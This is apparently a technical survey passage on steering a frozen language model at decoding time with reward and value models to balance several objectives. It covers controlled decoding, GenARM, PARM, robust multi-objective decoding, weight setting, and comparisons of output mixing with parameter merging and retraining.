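Reward and value models can replace separately aligned models. The developer keeps one language model frozen, trains a smaller model for each objective, and uses the smaller models' scores to adjust the probability of each next token. For one objective, the target distribution is the same as in tuning. For several objectives, the two approaches make different errors, and published tests give conflicting results on which does better.

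### Scoring an unfinished response

The best model for a reward r multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β). This formula is hard to apply directly, without tuning a model, because a reward model scores finished responses and the software has to choose the next token of an unfinished one. For example, a reward model might give a low score to "I can't tell you how to pick the lock, but" because the reply is useless if it stops there, even if a locksmith's phone number would come next.

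*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of using such a reward model anyway. GPT-4 compared each method's responses to 300 prompts with those of a model tuned with DPO. A score of 50 means a draw.

- ARGS applies the reward model to the unfinished text as it stands. It scored 26.9 and took about 8 seconds to write 128 tokens.
- Transfer-Q continues the text from each of ten candidate tokens and scores the continuations. It scored 33.7 and took 131 seconds. To save time, the continuations were only 20 tokens long, so the reward model still saw unfinished text.
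- CARDS samples short segments and uses the reward model to select among them. It scored 41.9 and took 87 seconds.

A value function suits the task better because it predicts the finished response's reward from the unfinished text. Researchers call a model trained to make this prediction a prefix scorer.

### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, built a general method around prefix scorers. Let V(s) be the average reward of the finished responses when the reference model continues from the text s. At each step, controlled decoding looks for the next-token distribution π that maximises

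λ × (expected V after the next token − V(s)) − KL(π || π_ref)

where the KL divergence covers only the next token. The part in brackets, called the advantage, measures how much the choice of token improves the expected outcome. The strength λ corresponds to 1/β. This objective has the same form as the one for whole responses, with V in place of the reward, so the same algebra gives the solution:

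π(t | s) ∝ π_ref(t | s) × exp(λV(s, t))

Suppose the reference model gives "Sure" and "Sorry" equal probability, and the replies it would write after them have average harmlessness scores of −1 and 1, respectively. With λ = 1, the rule gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.88.

Nobody can compute V exactly, so a network has to learn it. Mudgal and colleagues compared two training methods. The first is FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021. The reference model writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict each response's score from every prefix of that response. A single score is a noisy target, but the average over many completions of the same prefix approaches V. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the ideal loss, which would compare the network's predictions with V itself.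 The proof requires the responses to come from the reference model.

The paper's method, CD-Q, takes its targets from the scorer's predictions one token later. The target for a prefix s is the sum of π_ref(t | s) × V(s, t) over all next tokens t. The target comes from the actual reward only at the end token, so information about the reward gradually reaches earlier tokens as training continues. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model wrote, but it needs the reference model's probabilities during training.

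Developers can use a scorer in two ways. Tokenwise control applies the formula above at every token. Blockwise control has the reference model write K alternative blocks of M tokens, keeps the block with the highest score, and repeats from there until the response ends. If a block is as long as a whole response, this becomes best-of-K, which keeps the highest-scoring of K complete responses.

### Which values can be added together

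The expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is exactly the weighted sum of their expected values. If V₁ and V₂ are the value functions for helpfulness and harmlessness, the value function for 0.7 times helpfulness plus 0.3 times harmlessness is 0.7V₁ + 0.3V₂. A developer can therefore train one value function per objective and let the user set the weights, or have the software choose them for the worst case, as Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) do in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*.

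However, V scores a partial response as if the unmodified reference model will write the rest, when the software will actually keep steering the model. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenwise problem is more restrictive than the whole-response problem that PPO and DPO address.

The value that takes later steering into account is the soft value,

V_soft(s) = β log E[exp(r/β)]

where E averages over the reference model's continuations of s. The exponential gives good endings extra weight, because steering will make them more likely. This is the β log Z from the proof for one reward, the highest reward minus penalty that any distribution can achieve, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also shows. If V_soft replaces V in the tokenwise rule, with λ = 1/β, the rule gives exactly the next-token probabilities of the best model for the whole response.

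Soft values, however, do not add. Suppose two equally likely endings score (2, 0) and (0, 2) on two objectives, and let β = 1. Each objective's soft value is log((e² + 1)/2), or about 1.43, because steering for that objective alone would favour the ending that scores 2 on it. With equal weights, the combined reward is 1 for both endings, so its soft value is 1. The equally weighted sum of the separate soft values is about 1.43, which is too high because each value assumes steering towards a different ending.

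Mixing aligned models has this same flaw. A perfectly tuned model's log-probability for a token, minus the reference model's, equals the token's increase in soft value divided by β. Token-level mixing therefore adds soft values and leaves out the divergence correction. The excess of 0.43 in the example is −β times the logarithm of that correction.

When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the true soft value is at least the weighted sum of expected rewards and at most the weighted sum of soft values. The next table compares them for two first tokens to which the reference model assigns equal probability, with equal weights and β = 1.

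| First token | Equally likely endings | Expected rewards, added | Soft values, added | True soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 1 | 1.43 | 1 |
| b | (3, 3) or (−2, −2) | 0.5 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Resulting probability of b | | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Expected rewards are higher for a, since b leads to a bad ending half the time. But a steered model would nearly always reach b's good ending, so b is better. The formula in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the loss as β times the KL divergence from the distribution in use to the best one. The loss is 0.39 for adding expected rewards and 0.02 for adding soft values.

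Other examples reverse the ranking. If b always led to a score of 1.2 on both objectives, adding expected rewards would be exact, while adding soft values would wrongly favour a. Additive scorers therefore suit objectives that conflict late in a response. Mixed models are a better fit when the objectives agree but depend heavily on how the response turns out.

### How well controlled decoding worked

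Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, both as the language model and as the starting point for the scorers. Their simplest reward was response length. With this reward, tokenwise control lengthened responses more than DPO at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Blockwise control with CD-Q did even better, and with 6 alternatives per block it matched best-of-K with 50 complete responses.

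A single reward combining helpfulness and harmlessness was much harder to optimize. Tokenwise control did only slightly better than the other methods. Blockwise control substantially improved the win rate over the base model but did not match best-of-K.

The scorers' accuracy may explain this. On pairs of finished responses from Anthropic's dialogue data, the reward model picked the one that people preferred 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for the FUDGE scorer and 63.1 per cent for the CD-Q scorer. A perfect scorer would match the reward model on finished text, so these two lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing. They did no better on their training pairs, so overfitting was not the cause. Mudgal and colleagues suspect noisy training data.

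A scorer this noisy is least useful for comparing texts that differ by a single token, because the true difference is often small. Blocks of 32 tokens differ more, which is consistent with the paper's finding that shorter blocks generally gave worse trade-offs.

Mudgal and colleagues tested several rewards at once in only one experiment, using blockwise control and FUDGE scorers. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made responses longer. When they added a negative weight on length, responses returned to about their original length, but the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness fell.

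The experiment shows that a developer can change the balance after training, but not how good that balance is, because the researchers did not compare it with a retrained model or a mixture. The win rate may have fallen because shorter responses were less useful, or because the language model that judged them favoured longer ones. The experiment also did not test the tokenwise formula with several objectives, because it used blockwise control, which only ranks samples from the reference model.

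### Reward models that are also language models

Xu and colleagues avoid training a separate value function by changing the form of the reward. Their autoregressive reward model is a language model π_r, and the reward for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + … + log π_r(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This reward model trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, like an ordinary one. The loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between the two responses' summed token scores, multiplied by a small constant such as 0.05. Since each token has its own score, the model can score a next token without the rest of the response. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

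Guidance then becomes a product of probabilities again. For several objectives with weights w₁ to w_M, GenARM uses

π(t | s) ∝ π_base(t | s) × π_r1(t | s)^(w₁/β) × … × π_rM(t | s)^(w_M/β)

where π_base is the frozen model. Restricting rewards to log-probabilities loses nothing for whole responses. Any reward can take this form if one subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over all responses, which is the same for every response to a given prompt and so does not affect preferences.

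GenARM is closely related to MOD. Its loss is the DPO loss without the reference model, so multiplying a perfectly trained reward model by the base model gives the distribution that DPO aims for. If the weights add up to one and β is 1, the formula gives the weighted product of the aligned models that DPO would have produced.

The equivalence holds only for whole responses. Even with one objective, sampling from GenARM's product token by token is inexact, because the next-token probabilities of π_r do not depend on which continuations the base model would write. The reward model also starts as an ordinary language model, so the product counts the usual preference for common words twice. Proxy-tuning avoids this double counting by dividing by the untuned small model's probabilities.

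Even so, GenARM scored 51.4 against the DPO model in the GPT-4 comparison, well above the methods that applied an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. It was also faster than those methods, taking 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens.

Xu and colleagues then balanced helpfulness against harmlessness with Alpaca-7B as the base model. GenARM gave better trade-offs than parameter merging and did about as well as retraining for each balance. They kept the helpfulness exponent plus 0.2 times the harmlessness exponent equal to one, so the harmlessness exponent rose as high as 5. A user's 70/30 preference therefore does not translate directly into GenARM's exponents.

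### One reward model for every balance

GenARM needs a reward model for each objective and has to run all of them at every token. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a single model that takes the preference weights as input. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices. PARM inserts an 8-by-8 matrix between these two. Part of this matrix is the same for every user, and the rest is a linear function of the preference weights. Each training step draws random preference weights, computes the matrix, and updates the model to reduce the weighted sum of the objectives' losses.

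Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM does not keep the features for different objectives separate. Their network uses the weights differently. It computes one set of features for all users, then scales and shifts those features according to a weighted mix of short descriptions of the objectives.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAGE, a method that returned to separate reward models but replaced the fixed weighted sum with a game. Each objective is a player that may offer the language model any incentive for a token, up to the objective's weighted score. A player's payoff is its expected weighted score minus the expected incentive it offers. CAGE solves for the equilibrium at every token, over the 50 most probable candidates. Chen and colleagues prove that the result still maximises the user's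 weighted sum of scores, but with two penalties. One is a KL penalty multiplied by the number of objectives, and the other grows as any candidate's probability falls towards zero relative to the base model.

All three studies balanced helpfulness against harmlessness with Alpaca-7B and included MOD in the comparison. Each cell gives the hypervolume, then the mean inner product. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that a method equals or beats with at least one setting of the weights. The mean inner product is the weighted sum of the scores, averaged over the settings, so it is closer to what a user with particular weights gets. The scales differ between studies, so figures are comparable only within a column.

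| Method | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 90.0 / 2.15 | 88.7 / 2.36 | 114.1 / 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.3 / 0.80 | 97.7 / 1.78 | 110.7 / 0.506 |
| PARM | 113.4 / 2.59 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 102.6 / 0.502 |
| UniARM | – | 129.2 / 3.58 | – |
| CAGE | – | – | 261.3 / 0.795 |

Each group's method came first in its own test. On hypervolume, PARM ranked above GenARM and GenARM above MOD in the 2025 and February 2026 studies, but the order was the opposite in the May 2026 study. Chen and colleagues describe MOD as combining models in parameter space, which would be parameter merging, so their MOD results may not measure logit mixing.

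Mixing does better on the mean inner product, where MOD beats GenARM in all three columns, though only barely in the last. In the first column, GenARM has a larger hypervolume than MOD but a much lower mean inner product, so it can produce good balances without reliably producing the one the user asked for. GenARM's mean inner product rose from 0.80 to 1.78 when Xie and colleagues repeated a nearly identical test with shorter responses, so gaps of this size may depend on details of the setup.

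The results with three objectives are just as uneven. Lin and colleagues used 1.1B models to guide Llama 2 7B Chat and measured a hypervolume of 82.1 for PARM, compared with 44.4 for GenARM. In a similar test, CAGE raised GenARM's hypervolume only from 7.17 to 7.26, though its gain with two objectives was very large.

Researchers also disagree about whether a single model is better than several. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a small value model for each objective and combines them using the user's weights. It reports better trade-offs than both a single preference-conditioned value model and combinations of separately tuned models. Its iterative training improves the KL-penalised result from round to round, which addresses the main weakness of scoring each prefix by how the reference model would finish it. A possible drawback is that if the value models converged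 to each objective's soft value, their weighted sum would no longer exactly equal the soft value of the combined objective.

### Moving to another base model

The strongest practical argument for reward and value models is that the developer does not have to modify a large model. The next table compares the main designs for k objectives.

| Method | What the developer trains | What runs at each token |
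|---|---|---|
| MOD | k copies of the language model | All k copies |
| Controlled decoding | k prefix scorers | The frozen model and the scorers |
| GenARM | k autoregressive reward models | The frozen model and k reward models |
| PARM, UniARM | One reward model that takes the weights as input | The frozen model and one reward model |

When a new base model comes out, a developer using MOD has to tune all k copies again. Mudgal and colleagues instead reused their CD-Q scorers with different models. Scorers trained with PaLM 2-XXS worked about as well as best-of-K on two other PaLM 2 models, one tested on length and the other on helpfulness and harmlessness. A scorer also worked on a model already tuned with DPO. Blockwise control then needed 8 alternatives per block to reach a trade-off that had taken 32 without DPO.

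In principle, a prefix scorer should become less accurate after such a change, because V is an average over one model's continuations. A stronger model may finish a promising sentence well when the old one would have finished it badly. The scorers transferred anyway, which is encouraging, but the models came from one family, and each test used a single reward.

Autoregressive reward models have guided much larger models. Xu and colleagues steered the supervised 70B TÜLU 2 model with a 7B reward model, which closed more than 70 per cent of the gap to the 70B model tuned with DPO. For two objectives, Lin and colleagues used 7B models to guide Alpaca-65B. They also tested the multi-objective form of proxy-tuning, which Shi and colleagues had proposed but not tested. It reached a hypervolume of 96.6, compared with 114.8 for GenARM and 121.7 for PARM. However, its mean inner product was 2.94,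 higher than GenARM's 1.81 but lower than PARM's 3.46. Dividing each reward model's predictions by those of a separate starting model may therefore help the output follow the weights.

A small reward model can also largely determine the output. When Xie and colleagues guided TÜLU 2 13B with a 7B reward model, they set β to 0.1, which raises the reward model's token probabilities to the 10th power and leaves the larger model's unchanged. Greedy decoding would then choose a token that is 1.3 times as likely as another under the reward model, even if it is only a tenth as likely under the larger model. At that strength, high scores are weak evidence that the larger model's abilities survive.

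*Merge and Guide* builds a new base model for each request instead of keeping one frozen. It argues that base models differ in how far guidance can steer them, so no single one suits every balance of objectives. The first stage creates the base model by merging the parameters of several "backbone" models, each trained with the other objectives in mind. The second stage merges the value models in the same way and uses the result to adjust the base model's logits. Only two networks run at each token, however many objectives there are, but the developer has to tune copies of the language model, as with MOD.

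The first stage also seems fragile. It uses a merging method called Bone Soup, which has a setting that determines which backbone models to train. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) repeated it on a helpful-assistant task and found that the method's range of trade-offs collapsed at some values of this setting. The collapse was especially marked at 0.6, the value Bone Soup's developers had recommended.

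## How should the weights be set?

The ratio of the weights in a mixture sets the balance between the objectives, and their sum sets how far the mixture moves from the reference model. Equal weights often don't give the objectives equal influence, and no theorem determines which balance a user should want. A developer can ask the user, choose weights that protect whichever objective is doing worst, or predict suitable weights from the prompt.

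### Balance and strength

If the weights add up to S and the reference model gets the remaining 1 − S, the mixture is the best model for the same balance of rewards with a penalty of β/S instead of β. The next table keeps the weights of the lock-opening models at a ratio of 7 to 3 and changes only their sum. The reference logits, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.5, are invented.

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Penalty | Sure | Well | Sorry |
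|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no tuning | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.274 |
| 0.35, 0.15 | 2β | 0.361 | 0.441 | 0.198 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | β | 0.453 | 0.410 | 0.137 |
| 1.4, 0.6 | β/2 | 0.630 | 0.313 | 0.057 |

The probability of "Sorry" falls from 27 to 6 per cent although the balance never changes. A developer who sees too many apologies might therefore cut the harmlessness weight when the problem is that the mixture is too close to the reference model.

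The best sum of the weights depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues summarised Reddit posts, strengths above 1 gave better results than the original tuned model, so the penalty used in tuning it had been too strong. They also tuned PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as neutral prose without adding anything. In their example about student debt, the model invented claims at a strength of 0.011, rewrote the arguments faithfully at 2, and copied them word for word with stray characters added at 5.

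A wrong ratio also does more harm when the sum is higher. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that as the penalty weakens, a model tuned for one set of weights concentrates on the responses that those weights rank first. Users with other weights are then worse off, unless their weights rank the same responses first. It therefore makes sense to choose the ratio before raising the sum.

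### When 50/50 is not an equal balance

Suppose a developer trained the helpful model with β = 0.1 and the harmless model with β = 0.05. Because each model encodes its reward divided by its own β, an equal mixture multiplies the reference probability by

exp(0.5 × r₁/0.1 + 0.5 × r₂/0.05) = exp(5r₁ + 10r₂)

Harmlessness counts twice as much as helpfulness. To correct this, multiply each preference weight by its model's β and divide by the total.

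| Balance the user wants | Balance without correction | Corrected mixing weights | Resulting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 33/67 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.075 |
| 70/30 | 54/46 | 0.824, 0.176 | 0.085 |
| 90/10 | 82/18 | 0.947, 0.053 | 0.095 |

Doubling a reward has the same effect as halving β. If sᵢ is the number of points on reward i that the user regards as one unit of improvement, the mixing weight should be proportional to wᵢβᵢ/sᵢ. To calculate this, the developer has to know the KL penalty βᵢ that training actually imposed, the scale of each reward, and how much a point on one reward is worth in points on another. The penalty is often uncertain, as the errors in KL estimation showed, and the relative worth of points on different rewards is a value judgement.

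The reward scale is harder to see in models tuned with DPO. Their implied reward measures how consistently annotators preferred one response to another, so if annotators often disagreed about which response better met an objective, that objective has smaller rewards and less influence at the same weight and β.

A developer who doesn't know β or the reward scale can measure the spread of log(πᵢ/π_ref) over a sample of responses, because this log-ratio already contains r/β. Karmakar and colleagues use a similar measure to score candidate continuations. Their three scorers, all tuned with DPO from the same Qwen2.5-7B model, had typical spreads of 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. They calculate that equal weights give harmlessness 52 per cent of the influence, helpfulness 39 per cent and honesty 9 per cent.

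The method normally rescales each objective's scores to the same spread. When this rescaling was switched off, honesty fell from 0.660 to 0.414 and quality from 0.792 to 0.596, while safety barely changed. The sizes of these changes follow the order expected from the objectives' spreads. But the test also removed a second normalisation, between two parts of the selection rule, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the unequal spreads.

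Rescaling can amplify noise when it is done separately for each batch of seven candidates, as Karmakar and colleagues do. If all seven are equally honest, the small differences in their honesty scores are noise, and rescaling gives that noise the full weight assigned to honesty. Measuring the spread of each objective's scores once, over many prompts, would avoid this.

### Every efficient trade-off has its weights

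A trade-off is efficient if no other model does better on one objective without doing worse on another. For a model π, let Jᵢ(π) be the expected reward on objective i minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Maximising weighted sums of these regularised objectives can reach every efficient trade-off.

1. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities that π gives to responses, and KL divergence is convex in them. Each Jᵢ is therefore concave.
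2. Take any two models and choose between them at random for each response. By concavity, the combination scores at least the average of the two models on every Jᵢ.
3. The set of scores that models can reach or exceed therefore has no dents in its upper edge. At any point on that edge, some non-negative weights make the point the maximum of w₁J₁ + … + w_M J_M.
4. When the weights add up to one, this sum is the weighted reward minus a single KL penalty, and the geometric mixture maximises it.

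The converse holds too, even when some weights are zero, because the KL penalty makes the best model for any set of weights unique. *Which Preferences to Train On?* points out that, when training maximises only the weighted reward, an objective with a weight of zero can end up lower than it needs to be.

The argument applies to exact mixtures of whole responses and concerns their average scores. Suppose one response scores (1, 0) on two objectives, another (0, 1) and a third (0.4, 0.4). Alternating between the first two gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the third on both objectives, so with a weak penalty no weights favour the third. A user who reads only one response might still prefer the third.

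Efficiency does not guarantee a good balance, because a model that ignores harmlessness altogether can be efficient. If no one sets the weights, they can end up depending on who labelled the data. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows that a single reward model fitted to everyone's preferences learns an average weighted by each group's share of the data. If 80 per cent of the comparisons come from people who prefer response A nine times in ten, and the rest come from people who prefer it one time in ten, the reward model learns a preference of 74 per cent for A.

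### Protecting the worst-served objective

Son and colleagues choose weights without asking anyone, through a game that the software solves for each new block of text. One player chooses a distribution π over the next block. An adversary chooses the weights. The first player tries to maximise, and the adversary to minimise,

λ × (w₁V₁(π) + … + w_M V_M(π)) − KL(π || π_ref)

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected value of the next block for objective i, as predicted by a value function, and λ is the strength of steering. For any π, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst-served objective, so π has to raise the lowest score.

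The expression is linear in the weights and concave in π, so the minimax theorem allows the adversary to move first without changing the result. For fixed weights, the best π follows the same formula as in controlled decoding. Substituting it leaves the adversary to minimise

log E[exp(λ × (w₁V₁(z) + … + w_M V_M(z)))]

where the average covers blocks z from the reference model. This function is convex and has only one unknown per objective, so simple iterative methods can find its minimum. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight does at least as well.

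Suppose two equally likely blocks have values of (2, 0) and (0, 3), and λ is 1. Equal weights give expected values of 0.76 and 1.87. The adversary's best weights are 0.68 and 0.32. With these weights, π selects the first block 60 per cent of the time, and both objectives have an expected value of 1.2.

The algorithm, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), approximates this solution:

1. Sample K blocks from the reference model and score each with every value function.
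2. Start from equal weights and adjust them over a fixed number of steps, using the sampled blocks to estimate the slope.
3. Keep the block with the highest weighted value, and repeat from there.

Step 3 differs from the game's solution, which is usually random. In the example, RMOD would always keep the first block, which scores zero on the second objective. It can then balance the objectives only through later blocks, as the weights shift towards those on which the text so far scores poorly.

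Son and colleagues report that a larger λ concentrates the weights on the worst objective, but the exact solution can do the opposite. In the example, the first objective's weight falls from 1 at λ = 0.1 to 0.61 at λ = 10. At λ = 0.1, π can hardly move, so the adversary puts all the weight on the objective with the lower average. The reported pattern probably comes from step 2, where a small λ means small steps away from equal weights.

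The RMOD experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. On Anthropic's dialogue data, each response was scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of the reference model's response. With GPT-4o as judge, RMOD won 59.1 per cent of comparisons and the same procedure with fixed equal weights won 57.6 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. RMOD's advantage was larger when the judges were the reward models used to train the value functions. On another dataset with five objectives, equal weights made safety worse while improving the other four, whereas RMOD improved safety.

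The largest test used up to ten objectives, including autonomy, compassion and the right to life, for one-sentence comments on described situations. The lowest reward across objectives was always higher with RMOD than with equal weights, but it fell for both as objectives were added, since each new objective is another that can score lowest.

### Learning weights for existing models

RMOD steers one model with value functions. In *MPO* (Mixing Preference Optimization), Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) also aim to raise the worst-served objective, but they combine separately tuned models. They prove that the solution is a weighted product of the models. The best weights minimise the average of log Z over prompts, where Z is the total that normalises the product.

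To find the weights, the software starts with equal values. At each step, it draws a prompt, samples several responses from the reference model, and estimates the slope of log Z with respect to each weight. It then multiplies each weight by exp(−η × slope), where η is the step size, and rescales the weights so they add up to one. The final weights are the average across all steps. The paper's pseudocode leaves out a division by the reference probability that its formula requires, so anyone reimplementing the method will need to restore it.

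Wang and colleagues subtract β log E[exp(r/β)] from each reward before comparing them, which turns reward i into β log(πᵢ/π_ref). After the KL penalty, objective i's score is −β KL(π || πᵢ), so the "worst-served" objective is the one whose model π diverges from most. The method therefore finds the distribution whose largest divergence from any of the models is as small as possible.

In the three-response example used to prove the theorem, this puts a weight of 0.53 on model 1 and makes both divergences 0.32. But the expected rewards are still unequal, at 0.94 and 1.47, because the reference model favours the response that does best on the second objective. Equalising the original rewards would take a weight of 0.71. The subtraction also doesn't correct for unequal scales, because it leaves each reward's spread unchanged. The theorem assumes that all the models share one β.

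In their main test, Wang and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare each method's responses with the reference model's. The table shows each method's win rate on the objective where it did worst.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-objective model | 44.4 | 47.6 |
| Parameter merging, equal weights | 44.8 | 50.0 |
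| Retraining for the worst objective | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Mixing with learned weights | 46.3 | 53.1 |

The mixture with learned weights ranked first both times, though at β = 0.1 it still did worse than the untuned reference model on helpfulness. The comparison didn't include a mixture with equal weights, so the gain could come mostly from mixing outputs instead of parameters, not from learning the weights. In a smaller test on film reviews, a learned weight of 0.386 on positive sentiment, with the rest on brevity, gave a better worst-case score than six evenly spaced alternatives.

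At β = 0.1, the method gave the humour model a weight of almost zero. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmless model already earned a high humour reward. The GPT judges, however, preferred the harmless model's humour to the reference model's only 46.3 per cent of the time, so the humour model looked redundant by the reward but not by the judges' preferences.

### Weights for each prompt

One set of weights is unlikely to suit both a medical question and a request for a limerick. *Preference Orchestrator* trains a small network to predict weights from the prompt. For each prompt in a preference dataset, every reward model scores the response that annotators preferred, and a softmax over the scores gives the target weights. Developers can use the network's predicted weights in training or as defaults for users who state no preference.

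Applying softmax to the preferred response's scores relies on that response scoring highly on whatever mattered for the prompt, but it may instead score highly on whatever was easy. Suppose the preferred answer to a cooking question scores 2 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, and the rejected answer scores 2 and −1. The two differ only in helpfulness, yet softmax gives harmlessness 73 per cent of the weight. Basing the weights on the difference between the two responses' scores would fit the stated aim better.

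Other methods adapt the weights without such training. Luo and colleagues, for example, start with the user's weights and then adjust them. Son and colleagues describe earlier work that combines models to predict the user's prompt as well as possible, but a model can predict a question well without being tuned for what a good answer requires.

### Do results follow the weights?

A small change in the weights can have a large effect or almost none. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to answer or refuse a risky question, answering earns one more point of helpfulness, and refusing earns one more point of harmlessness. If the weights sum to 1 and β = 0.1, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the exact mixture's probability of answering from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that probability only from 99.75% to 99.97%.

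| Weight on helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Nearly all the change happens at weights between 0.3 and 0.7. With greedy decoding, the response to each prompt changes abruptly at some weight, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over prompts that switch at different weights.

Raising an objective's weight can lower that objective's score. If the second of two rewards is always three times the first, moving weight from the second to the first makes the combined model less likely to produce good responses, so both scores fall.

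Experiments give mixed evidence on how predictably the weights control the output. In the tests of model arithmetic, combining prompted copies of one model gave smooth control over style. Shi and colleagues used negative weights, changed in equal steps, to make a model less harmless. Its harmlessness score fell by 3.7 points at the first step but by only 0.3 at the third. Karmakar and colleagues found that their scores hardly followed the weights, even with rescaling. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 from two other settings, one with half the weight on honesty and one with none. They tested only seven settings, so the correlation of 0.21 between weights and results is very uncertain.

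The sensitive range of weights also differs between objectives. *Which Preferences to Train On?* trained single models that read the weights in the prompt. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it collapsed the range of trade-offs for humour and helpfulness. Training on more extreme weights restored that range. A developer who mixes models should likewise test each pair of objectives separately, starting with a coarse grid of weights and adding settings where the results change fastest.

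## How do mixed models compare with merged and retrained ones?

In direct tests, mixing the models' predictions has usually given better trade-offs than averaging their parameters. It has sometimes done better than retraining and sometimes worse. Most of this evidence dates from 2024. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 beat parameter merging by a wide margin, but their developers rarely compared them with a mixture.

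### The standard test

Researchers usually compare two objectives at a time. They raise one weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 while lowering the other from 1 to 0, and generate responses to the same prompts at each of the eleven settings. A separate reward model for each objective scores every response. The two average scores at each setting are the coordinates of a point on a graph, and the points trace a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. A method does better if its curve lies further up and to the right.

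These averages don't show how a model reaches its balance. A developer who picks one of two models at random for each prompt gets an average on the straight line between their scores. A curve must rise above that line to show that combining the models works better than choosing between them at random.

The main alternatives to mixing in this test are parameter merging and retraining. The merging method is usually rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, with the preference weights as the merging weights. Retraining, often called multi-objective RLHF, requires a new model for every setting of those weights, so a full curve takes eleven training runs.

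### The 2024 tests with Llama 2

Shi and colleagues ran this test on two tasks with Llama 2 7B, using PPO for every single-objective model. For summaries of Reddit posts, they tuned one model for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. The curve for mixing generally lay above those for merging and retraining.

The other task used the assistant models tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Mixing clearly beat merging for every pair of objectives, but it did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. With all three objectives weighted equally, mixing's overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher than merging's.

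That percentage is hard to interpret, because a reward model trained on comparisons determines only the differences between scores. If merging averaged 1.000 and mixing 1.128, the improvement would be 12.8 per cent. Adding one point to every score would cut it to 6.4 per cent without changing the responses. The position of the curves is better evidence than the percentage.

Mixing's win over retraining on Reddit also needs an explanation, because exact retraining with the same rewards and the same β would produce the exact mixture. The retraining runs may have stopped short of their optimum. The mixture may also have scored higher on reward because it moved further from the reference model, a distance that wasn't measured because the evaluation used greedy decoding. It could easily be estimated by sampling responses from the token-level mixture and summing the log-ratio between the mixture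 and the reference model over the tokens of each response.

Results were similar in the tests with DPO-style training on safety data, where mixing generally did better than merging and slightly worse than retraining. The methods differed much more with negative weights. At weights of 5 and −4, the merged model repeated the word "Start" over and over, while the mixture still wrote readable text.

### Why averaging parameters can miss the optimum

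Merging can produce the best model for a weighted reward only if some average of the single-objective models' parameters gives that model. Shi and colleagues prove that this condition can fail with a reverse KL penalty, with any penalty that is not a barrier function, and with many that are.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and assigns logits of a, b² and 0 to responses A, B and C. The reference model has a = b = 0, so it gives all three responses equal probability, and β is 1. The first reward scores the responses 0, 4 and 0, and the second scores them 2, 4 and 0. One training run reaches its optimum with b = 2 and the other with b = −2. The sign of b doesn't affect either model's output because b is squared.

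| Model | a | b | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the first reward | 0 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 |
| Best for the second reward | 2 | −2 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| Equal mixture of outputs | – | – | 0.047 | 0.936 | 0.017 |
| Equal average of parameters | 1 | 0 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

Both models give B a much higher probability than the alternatives, and so does the mixture, which is exactly optimal here. In the merged model, the two values of b cancel, and B's probability falls to 21 per cent. No other merging weights reach the optimum, because it requires a = 1. Only an equal average gives that value, and it always sets b to zero.

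If both runs had ended with b = 2, merging would have given the exact optimum. The theorem has the same limitation, because it proves only that merging fails for some choice of network, rewards and weights. It doesn't show that merging fails with ordinary language models, or how much reward is lost when it does. It also compares merging with the true optimum, which token-by-token mixing generally misses too.

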